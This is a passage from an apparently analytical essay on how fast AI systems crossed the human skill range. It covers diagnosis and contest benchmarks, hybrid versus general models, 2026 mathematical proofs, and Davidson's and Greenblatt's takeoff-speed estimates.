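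*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a scaffold for medical diagnosis built by Microsoft researchers. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and another language model, which had the full case file, revealed only what they asked for. The 304 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them for difficulty and teaching value.

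The 21 physicians were all generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They had unlimited time and could order any number of tests, but could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The ban was reasonable because the answers were online, but doctors normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer hard cases to specialists. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best got 41%.

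The orchestrator has one model play five doctors, who keep a list of likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 on its own suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a simulated cost of $3,431. Under the orchestrator, o3 asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

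| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several orchestrated panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o alone was already more accurate than the best physician and cheaper than the average one, so the orchestrator did not produce this crossing. It raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models tested, with larger gains for weaker models. For o3, it mainly cut the cost of tests, and only the version with several panels was significantly more accurate than o3 alone. The physicians tried only the 56 newest cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so the difference in cases doesn't explain the gap.

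The physicians' low score may understate their ability, just as a bad prompt can understate a model's. Nobody has measured how much higher they would have scored with their usual references. The result therefore shows when AI passed the level of a generalist working from memory, which is lower than that of a doctor at work.

### Possible and observed dates

A crossing has two dates. The *possible date* is when weights that were good enough first existed. The *observed date* is when someone showed that an AI system had reached the human level, which needs a working method and a test with a human score as well as the weights. In symbols, the observed date can be no earlier than

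$$\max(t_{\text{weights}},\ t_{\text{method}},\ t_{\text{test}}).$$

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and needed only a plain prompt in the diagnosis study, but the comparison with physicians came out in mid-2025, so the test came after both the model and the method. For Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, the method was the last to arrive. Anthropic released the model in July 2026, and Strands Agents' result came after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September.

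The choice of date can lengthen or shorten the traversal time. In an invented example, a company releases a model in January 2022 that could match beginners at some task if it wrote out its reasoning, but nobody tries this until January 2023. In July 2024 another company releases a model that could match the best people with a suitable scaffold, which someone builds in October 2024.

| | Low human level | High human level | Traversal time |
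| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible dates | January 2022 | July 2024 | 30 months |
| Observed dates | January 2023 | October 2024 | 21 months |

In general,

$$T_{\text{observed}} = T_{\text{possible}} + (\text{delay at the high level} - \text{delay at the low level}),$$

which here is 30 + (3 − 12) = 21 months. Equal delays cancel out. If people work harder on elicitation as models get closer to expert level, the later delay will be shorter and AI will seem to cross the human range faster than it did. If expert-level work needs elaborate scaffolds and beginner-level work needs none, the bias goes the other way. Mixing the two kinds of date is worse. In this example, it gives 18 months or 33, depending on which end uses which date.

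The possible dates are better for estimating how fast models improve, because they don't depend on when somebody happened to try a different prompt, but the observed dates matter more for estimating how much warning people get. If a model has an ability for a year before anyone finds it, other people could have found it at any point in that year without training anything.

Possible dates are always provisional, since a better method may later show that an older model was good enough. Researchers can look for such cases by running old models with new scaffolds, if the company still offers them. A possible date also needs a stated budget, because with no limit on attempts, almost any model that sometimes succeeds would count as having crossed. For example, a model that solves a hard problem on 1% of attempts will solve it 99.3% of the time if it gets 500 independent attempts and a perfect checker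 picks out any correct solution.

### Chess clocks and human budgets

Chess programs had the same gap, because they play better with more time to search. The computing power they used took about seven years to grow tenfold, so letting a program search ten times as long per move could have brought a crossing forward by about seven years.

Chess hardware, like the weights of a foundation model, was capable of a crossing before anyone had the method to achieve it. A modern program could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 computer, three years before Deep Blue won. So the older record doesn't clearly show when crossings became possible either. But chess players compete under a clock, so nobody can claim a crossing by giving the machine a week per move, and the return on extra search was fairly predictable. By contrast, nobody could have predicted from the cost of running GPT-6 Astra that a cheaper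 scaffold would raise its score by 37 points.

Language models rarely face such a clock. Whether they should depends on why we want to date the crossing. An employer deciding whether to use AI needs it to be affordable, so a crossing at $3,400 a puzzle is of little use. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should care what the model can do on a large budget, because an attacker may need it to succeed only once. A model can't cross under human limits on cost and time before it crosses without them, and giving both dates would serve both readers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* already plots cost per task beside each score.

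Comparing the costs of people and AI depends on how the human cost is measured. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The test has far fewer games than that, so people were still cheaper. ARC Prize suggests that a closer comparison is the price of electricity equal to the energy a brain uses, which is 0.067 cents per game, or about 19,000 times less than the fee. The fee is more relevant to an employer, who has to pay people for their time.

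Tools raise a similar difficulty. When GPT-6 Astra could run its own code on ARC-AGI-3, it built maze solvers and planners for individual games, while the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. Testing the model without tools would be fairer, but few people use it that way. Giving people their normal tools seems better for working out when AI could do a job, but those tools now include language models. A physician who can consult o3 may do about as well as o3, in which case the human level rises with every new model.

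## Language models joined to search or specialised training

A *hybrid system* is a language model joined to search, an automatic checker or further training for one domain. Hybrids are hard to assign to a reference class because they can combine foundation models with methods from earlier specialised systems, and a forecaster might want to keep those two classes separate. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, began with a pretrained language model, as today's assistants do, but it learned to prove theorems through the AlphaZero algorithm, which had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go.

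Some of the first results near the top of the human range came from hybrids, which join a language model to search or specialised training. Counting these as foundation models makes general AI seem to have reached that level earlier than it did, while counting them as specialised systems adds some very quick crossings to the older record for such systems.

### Propose, check and retrain

Most hybrids use a similar loop. A language model proposes many candidate solutions or next steps. A checker tests them, and a search procedure uses the results to decide what to try next. Developers may then train the model on the candidates that passed, to improve its later proposals.

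AlphaProof checks its proofs with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Few people write proofs in Lean, so there was little to train on. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how the company fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the statements by searching through possible steps. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made AlphaProof more likely to repeat the choices that had led to it, which helped with harder problems. Nobody had to mark the work, and even a mistranslated problem was useful practice as long as Lean could check the answer.

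Most checkers are less reliable than Lean, but a rough checker can do nearly as well as a perfect one if the rules allow many attempts. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for a contest problem and only ten are right. All ten pass a rough set of tests, but so do 1% of the wrong ones, which leaves about 110 programs. A single submission chosen at random from these would be right 9% of the time. Fifty submissions would include a right one 99.8% of the time, compared with 5% for 50 programs picked at random from the original 10,000.

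### From silver to gold in mathematics

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

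The systems had easier conditions than the students in some ways. People first translated the problems into formal language for them. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

AlphaGeometry 2 was narrower still. Its language model was based on Gemini, but Google DeepMind trained it from scratch on artificial geometry problems and joined it to a program that derives consequences by fixed rules. According to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, the system solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the past 25 years, compared with 54% for its predecessor.

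A year later Google DeepMind did better with a simpler design. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the answers but did not examine the system. OpenAI announced the same score that month for an experimental reasoning model that also worked in ordinary language.

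Google DeepMind gave the 2025 Gemini system extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some hints about how to approach the Olympiad. The system no longer needed the formal language, the proof checker or the separate geometry program. Claude Opus 5, which got full marks in July 2026, is a stricter example of a general model. The delay between hybrid and generalist is therefore at most one year if Gemini counts as a general model despite its extra mathematical training, or at most two years if it doesn't.

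Both figures are upper limits because the Olympiad takes place once a year. A general model that could have earned 28 points in October 2024 could not have been tested on new Olympiad problems until July 2025. Google DeepMind had already tested a natural-language system on the 2024 problems, and called the results promising but gave no score.

### o1-ioi and o3 in programming

The comparison in programming is cleaner because two OpenAI systems attempted the same problems. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for school students with six programming problems, each divided into subtasks. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best attempt at each subtask counts. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the company entered o1-ioi in the 2024 contest and later gave the same problems to o3.

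OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving its general reasoning model o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems. Staff also designed a strategy for choosing what to submit:

1. They divided each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote test inputs, and other programs of its own filtered out invalid ones.
3. Software ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped the ones that gave identical outputs.
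4. It ranked the groups using a trained scoring function, with penalties for failing tests. Staff had tuned the penalties on earlier years' contests.
5. It submitted the best candidates in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI dropped nearly all of this for o3. The model received each problem whole and produced 1,024 samples, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

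| | o1-ioi | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | o1 plus extra programming | Much more computation than o1 |
| Programs sampled | 10,000 per subtask | 1,024 per problem |
| IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions per problem (gold was about 360 of 600) | 213 | 395.64 |
| IOI 2024 score with 10,000 submissions per problem | 362.14 | not given |
| Rating on the contest site CodeForces | 2214 (98th percentile) | 2724 (99.8th percentile) |

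Fifty random submissions per problem would have earned o1-ioi about 156 points. Submitting everything earned 362, so the strategy recovered only

$$\frac{213 - 156}{362 - 156} \approx 28\%$$

of what perfect selection could have added. Gold-level programs were among the candidates, but the hand-made strategy mostly failed to find them. Better selection alone can't explain o3's score, though. At 396 points, o3 beat the best score that any selection from o1-ioi's programs could have produced, so it must also have written better programs.

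o3 did part of the checker's work itself. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was simpler but slower and compared the two programs' answers. OpenAI says this habit emerged from reinforcement learning and that nobody designed it.

The original o1 had a CodeForces rating of 1673, and the extra programming training for o1-ioi raised it to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the sample tests raised the rating to 2092, and o1-ioi's full strategy raised it to 2214. More than half of the 541-point gain came from rejecting programs that failed the sample tests.

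OpenAI didn't try a hand-made strategy on o3, so this comparison doesn't show that such strategies have become useless. The o3 model also had far more training computation and some newer data, so its advantage may come more from scale than from generality. But o3 transfers better to other work. Without a specialised strategy, it solved 22.8 percentage points more of a set of real software repairs than o1 did. Much of o1-ioi's procedure depends on having sample tests and 50 attempts without penalty, as in a contest, and these aren't available when repairing software for a customer.

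Developers kept building hybrids for the contest after general models had reached gold. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a strategy much like o1-ioi's to take gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, to gold on the 2025 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that writes up to 2,000 programs per subtask, in up to 50 rounds of 40, and sees the official judge's verdicts on earlier programs before writing more. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) added specialised training with contest problems, artificial examples of reasoning, and rewards for programs that ran correctly.

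Hybrids, which join language models to search or specialised training, came both before and after the general-purpose models. A developer with a weaker or cheaper model can use search and specialised training to reach a level that a stronger model reaches without them.

### Where specialised parts still help

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, combines Gemini models with search, without specialised training or any change to the models' weights. The user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. The models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needed. It also improved the scheduling of Google's data centres. It can work on any subject where a computer can score the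 answer, but it depends entirely on that score.

In protein design, specialised models still do some of the work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general models can design proteins using reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which designs to test. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, had an overall success rate of 19% in 2023, when its developers tested 95 designs for each of five targets.

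If the two systems were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 500. But the comparison is uneven, because the two sets of targets only partly overlap and OpenAI notes that hit rates depend on how strictly people screen the designs and define binding. Success also varied widely among GPT-6.2's targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) gives 18 successes for one target and one for another.

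Other protein tasks give a mixed picture:

| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small binding proteins, in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2 with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a fixed part, on a computer | 43.7% (unreleased model), GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold, on a computer | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
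| Fitting a small molecule to a protein, on a computer | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole structure from its sequence | Behind | Ahead |

OpenAI acknowledges that memorised examples may have raised some of the computer scores. GPT-6.2 did much better in a second laboratory experiment, where 70% of 182 redesigned antibody loops bound their target, but it started from existing antibodies. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and its developers at the Institute for Protein Design have since made a newer model, *RFD4-Proteina*, with the chip company NVIDIA. Beating RFdiffusion therefore doesn't show that general models have caught up with the best specialised ones.

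Some protein models are hard to put in either group. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a relative of the company's GPT models trained specially on proteins. *AMix-2* (2026), from Chinese laboratories including one at Tsinghua University, puts protein sequences and ordinary words into a shared vocabulary, so a single model can both discuss and design proteins. If developers train every large model on enough protein data, the distinction between specialised and general training will disappear for this domain.

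### The mathematical results of 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Much bigger results followed within months, and those whose methods are known came from general models.

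In September OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a flow that starts smoothly, under a smooth outside force, can speed up without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company used an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and that the group that found the proof had about 10,000 copies of it. The copies could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof 88 hours after the first copy started work, by which time they had written about 130 billion tokens (pieces of text). GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

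The search was enormous, but its methods weren't specific to fluids, and OpenAI gave the same kind of system all the open Millennium problems and several others. Staff did steer the search. After nearly 100 copies solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours, staff moved more copies to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from separate groups and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline but mathematicians at OpenAI in its summary.

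Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University worked more closely with their models. They spent almost a year on related problems with Claude and Codex (Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). Lean confirmed their proof before people could follow it. Buckmaster found the models' English explanation barely readable, according to Scientific American.

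Lean was most important for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude and released it without an ordinary paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to check by hand. According to Williams, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs on it the next day and verified every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

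These systems used general weights, so AlphaProof's specialised training was not necessary for solving even the hardest problems. Whether Lean makes them hybrids depends on when they used it. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI describes Lean as a step after the discovery. For the Riemann hypothesis, a 17-million-line proof would have been of little use without a checker, whether or not Lean guided the search. General models still get a great deal of mathematical training.

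### Rules for classifying a hybrid

It is easier to classify a result than a model. GPT-6.2 is a general model, but the binding proteins came from GPT-6.2 together with specialised models. For each result, a forecaster can ask four questions:

1. How much of the training served only this domain?
2. Would the result stand if someone removed the automatic checker from the process that found it?
3. Can the whole system do tasks outside the domain?
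4. Do the same weights serve other purposes?

The first question is often the hardest to answer because companies rarely publish how they divide their training, so the rule can rely mainly on the other three. A result belongs with foundation models if the same weights serve unrelated purposes, the system transfers to other domains, and the search didn't need a checker. It belongs with specialised systems if developers made the weights for one domain and the system cannot work outside it. Anything else is a hybrid, and a forecaster should calculate traversal times with and without hybrids.

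| | AlphaProof, 2024 | o1-ioi, 2024 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes system, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training for the domain alone | Weeks of practice on millions of formal problems | An extra round of programming | None described |
| Need for an automatic checker | Essential at every step | 213 points with the selection strategy, about 156 without | Lean came after the proof |
| Transfer to other tasks | Formal mathematics only | Limited by a strategy made for contests | Also solved a related problem, and the model did well on other benchmarks |
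| Same weights for other purposes | No | No, though they started from o1 | Yes |
| Class | Specialised | Hybrid | Foundation model |

AlphaProof counts as specialised here even though it contains a language model. According to Nature Asia (2025), its makers found that even within mathematics it had difficulty with types of problem unlike those in competitions. AlphaEvolve and the binding-protein work are hybrids because both use general weights but need a separate scorer or specialised models. The 2025 Gemini result is a borderline case. Google DeepMind planned to offer subscribers a version of the model that produced it, and the case for counting the original as a foundation model depends on how similar the two were.

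The rule puts AlphaProof in a different class from the general models that followed it, but progress on either can help the other. A better pretrained model gives AlphaProof better proposals, and proofs that Lean accepts can become training data for a general model.

### What a delay would mean for traversal times

The two matched pairs are imperfect comparisons. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver, and the later Gemini model reached gold on different problems. o1-ioi did only about as well as the median contestant under the contest's limit of 50 submissions, so o3 was the first of the two to reach gold by the official rules. AlphaCode 2 and o1 make a better comparison because they reached similar levels on CodeForces. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode 2 (December 2023) used a hand-made strategy with up to a million candidates per problem and reached the 85th percentile. OpenAI reported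 the 89th percentile for o1 in September 2024.

| Level | Hybrid or specialised system | More general model | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeForces, 85th percentile | AlphaCode 2, December 2023 | o1, September 2024 | About 9 months |
| Mathematical Olympiad, silver | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | Up to 12 months |
| IOI 2024, gold score | o1-ioi, September 2024, with 10,000 submissions per problem | o3, February 2025, with 50 | About 5 months |

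If such delays are typical, including hybrids can make a traversal look much quicker. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was at the 11th percentile on CodeForces. The o1-ioi system, a hybrid, was at the 98th in September, four months later. Among general models, o3 had passed that level by February 2025, nine months after GPT-4o's release. Excluding hybrids therefore more than doubles the measured time, but both times are under a year, while chess programs took 26 years to go from strong club level to the top. The treatment of hybrids matters for measuring the pace of general models, but it hardly affects whether these traversals were faster than the one in chess.

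The choice matters more for whether skills cross together. Developers build hybrids in subjects where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and those skills cross early and separately. In the averaging model, this increases the spread of crossing dates, $s$. If general models reliably follow within a year, the added spread is small, and a hybrid's crossing gives about a year's notice of a general model's. In subjects where answers are hard to check, there may be no hybrid to give that notice.

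A few cases in which a general model caught up with a hybrid can't establish that general models reliably do so. We know about these cases because the general model did catch up, and because companies like to announce it when that happens. Suppose someone had listed ten hybrids as each was released, and general models had overtaken three of them after 5, 9 and 12 months, while the other seven were still ahead after three years. The average delay for those three would be under nine months, but the median for all ten would be more than three years, and its exact length would still be unknown.

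DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a specialised system, predicted protein structures with close to laboratory accuracy in 2020. Six years later, OpenAI's best general models still performed worse than specialised ones at the same task.

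## What forecasting models infer about takeoff

Many models of how long takeoff will last extend the formula $T = w/g$ from a single task to general ability. Forecasters estimate $w$, the OOMs of effective compute that separate a weaker general AI from a stronger one, and divide it by $g$, the OOMs that developers add each year. Evidence about how AI crossed the human range mostly affects the estimate of $w$, and forecasters disagree about which crossings to use.

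### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It covers the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. The model weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020, and "readily" means that firms could profitably automate the task within a year. The *effective FLOP gap* is how much more effective compute developers need to train the AI at the end of this period than the AI at the start. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess was 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, though he found anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible.

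Davidson calls this period takeoff, but takeoff in the sense used here begins roughly when that period ends. He expected AI to then go from matching professionals at every cognitive task to far surpassing them in less than a year.

Davidson expected effective compute to grow by about 0.5 OOMs a year if people did all the research, so crossing the 4-OOM gap would take 8 years. A more detailed simulation with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years, or 5 once AI took over some of the research. Across many runs of the simulation with randomly chosen inputs, the median was about three years, and 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

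In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weighs several kinds of evidence about the size of the gap:

| Evidence | Davidson's reading | Weight, from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some domains need more training computation than others | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Ability grows with computation within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs | 2–3 OOMs | 3 |
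| Animals with larger brains can do more | 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Long tasks give less feedback for the same training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Firms find it hard to automate only part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

Davidson drew his evidence within single domains from Go and language. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 Elo points below the best Go player. Each doubling of training compute gave AlphaGo 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range took four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs). For language, he started from GPT-3, which had about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. He guessed that AI would need two more increases of that size, or 5 OOMs, to go from performing 20% of language tasks to performing all of them. He lowered this to 4 OOMs because later training methods use compute more efficiently.

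Davidson estimated differences between domains from a projection of GPT models' scores on a set of language benchmarks. The models would reach 90% on the first benchmark 4 to 5 orders of magnitude before the last. He lowered this to 3 to account for better training methods, then added 2 because jobs vary more than language benchmarks do. He also compared AlphaStar, the StarCraft system, with the first GPT, a network of similar size. AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much computation to train.

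### The reviewer's objection

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's work argued that the human range within one domain is the wrong kind of evidence, because AI had already crossed the whole range in some domains without starting on others. So the distance from a Go novice to a Go champion doesn't show how far AI must progress between the first useful job it can do and the last.

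Using that distance can overstate the gap because it includes a lot of skill that nobody pays for. Only the very best Go players earn a living from the game, and people differ at it partly because some have practised more. Using it can also understate the gap because it leaves out how much harder some jobs are for AI than others.

The reviewer preferred roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of all intellectual work as a landscape. Each region's area is the size of its market, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with the people who compete to do it, measured in orders of magnitude. As effective compute grows, water rises and covers more of the land. Davidson's gap is how far the water must rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering the highest peak. Go is a tiny patch of this landscape, which doesn't show the distance from novice to champion.

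The reviewer accepted the evidence from brain size and IQ, but only as a lower bound on the gap. Even among jobs that require the same minimum IQ in a person, AI will find some much harder than others, so it has further to go than a person whose IQ is rising. The reviewer added that Davidson shouldn't average lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, then it is at least 5, not 3.5.

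Davidson's report now includes Moravec's landscape, and he credits David Schneider-Joseph with the point. He also calls the ranges within a single domain low-end estimates, because crossing the range in one domain is easier than crossing it in all of them. For Go, he gives a second range that starts just below professional level, where players can begin to earn money. This halves the distance to about 1,400 Elo points, or 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

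This answers only part of the objection. Davidson still gives the within-domain evidence a weight of 3, and his overall guess of 4 OOMs is below the minimum of 5 that he infers from long tasks. He can defend this because he has little confidence in that minimum, but his guess is then a compromise between arguments rather than a measurement.

The averaging model of general ability supports the reviewer. It combines the width of a single skill's curve, $w$, and the spread between skills, $s$, as $\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$. If $w$ is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and $s$ is 5, the combined width is 5.4 OOMs. Changing $w$ to 1 or 3 gives 5.1 or 5.8. Even accurate traversal times for chess or Go are therefore weak evidence about Davidson's gap.

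The reviewer thought that if Davidson's framework was right, takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted, because the gap was probably larger. But the reviewer also thought that a new trick, as unexpected as written-out reasoning had been, might take AI across the gap within a few years. The framework treats every such advance as a gain in efficiency, so it can't represent a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

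### Human standard deviations per OOM

Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from Redwood Research, measures AI ability in standard deviations (SDs) of human skill within a profession. If skill among 2 million people follows a bell curve, someone 1 SD above the median is better than 84% of them, someone 2 SDs above ranks about 50,000th, and someone 4 SDs above ranks 63rd. Someone 5 SDs above would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

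Greenblatt estimates that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) per order of magnitude of effective compute, while developers also get three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. He is very uncertain about the 1.2 figure, describing his view as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

Some of the evidence comes from exams with known distributions of human scores. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.9 SDs on a calculus exam, and about 1 SD overall. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, so the overall gain was 0.7 to 1 SD per OOM. On the bar exam, scores rose by about 2.4 SDs relative to first-time candidates, or 1.6 to 2.4 SDs per OOM.

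OpenAI's reasoning models improved at a similar rate. On CodeForces and on AIME, a US mathematics contest for school students, o1 did about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much computation as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. These tenfold increases were in reinforcement learning, not in training as a whole. Developers can increase reinforcement learning tenfold with little extra spending while it is a small part of the training budget, but not once it is most of the budget.

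AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo from October 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, and it improved much more steeply. Between about the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, its rating rose from 2400 Elo, roughly the level of the world's 1,000th-best player, to 4000, somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs, which gives

$$\frac{1.9}{\log_{10}(40/15)} \approx 4.5$$

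SDs per OOM. He puts the likely figure at 2 to 4, for several reasons:

- He read the ratings off a graph by eye, and had no data comparing separate training runs of the best size for their budget.
- Comparing hours within one run can make progress look too fast, partly because developers make smaller adjustments to the weights as training goes on.
- A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seemingly needed more computation to reach the same ratings.
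- Without search during play, the gain might be closer to 1 SD per OOM.

Davidson read AlphaGo Zero's published curves more cautiously, estimating a gain of 300 to 700 Elo points per doubling. At that rate, the rise from 2400 to 4000 Elo takes 0.7 to 1.6 OOMs, which works out to 1.2 to 2.8 SDs per OOM. The low end, 1.2 SDs per OOM, is no faster than Greenblatt's figure for language models.

Brain size suggests an even steeper rate. Greenblatt gets up to 6 SDs of IQ per OOM, or about 3 if a tenfold larger brain corresponds to a hundredfold increase in training. Grace's 2015 estimate of about 2 SDs per doubling comes to more than 6 per OOM, and Davidson's figures imply nearly 4. All three estimates extrapolate the same weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, so they don't confirm each other. Greenblatt gives this evidence little weight, but it raises his best guess somewhat.

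### Counting years or computation

If AI gains $k$ SDs per OOM and developers add $g$ OOMs a year, the time from the median to the best of 2 million people is

$$T = \frac{5}{k \times g}.$$

Greenblatt puts $g$ at about 1.2 for AI today. For AlphaGo Zero, we can take the middle of his range, 3 SDs per OOM.

Chess is a third case. The average player is rated about 1500, and the highest rating on record is 2882. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per OOM, so this gap is 5.7 OOMs. If it is also about 5 SDs, chess programs gained 0.9 SDs per OOM.

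| Case | SDs per OOM | OOMs from median to best | OOMs added per year | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero's rate at language models' pace | 3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.9 | 5.7 | 0.14 | 41 |
| Chess programs' rate at language models' pace | 0.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

How quickly language models crossed the human range, compared with older specialised systems, depends on whether we count years or computation. They look far faster in years, but per unit of computation AlphaGo Zero was probably the fastest, and chess programs were only slightly slower than language models.

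The chess figures mix two kinds of computation, since chess programs used theirs while playing and language models use theirs mostly in training. Even so, most of the difference between 41 years and 3.5 comes from how quickly developers added computation. A forecaster who expects general AI to take decades because chess did is therefore assuming that computing power will grow as slowly as it did for chess programs. At the faster pace of 1.2 OOMs a year, developers would also cross Davidson's 4-OOM gap in 3.3 years instead of 8, even without help from AI.

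The 3.5 years may still be too short. Greenblatt expects the bell curve to overstate the pace of progress near the top of the human range, because AI has historically taken longer to get through it. In his alternative, each OOM improves AI's rank among professionals twentyfold. Going from 1,000th to first in a field of 2 million would then take 2.3 OOMs, or 1.9 years, compared with about 1.2 years on the bell curve. He thinks this alternative becomes too slow beyond the best human, since the best Go program developers could build today would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

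Another problem is that the SDs come from different groups. The exam SDs are for everyone who took the test, while the 5 SDs are for people within a profession, who usually differ less. Greenblatt acknowledges this but doubts it matters much compared with the other errors.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

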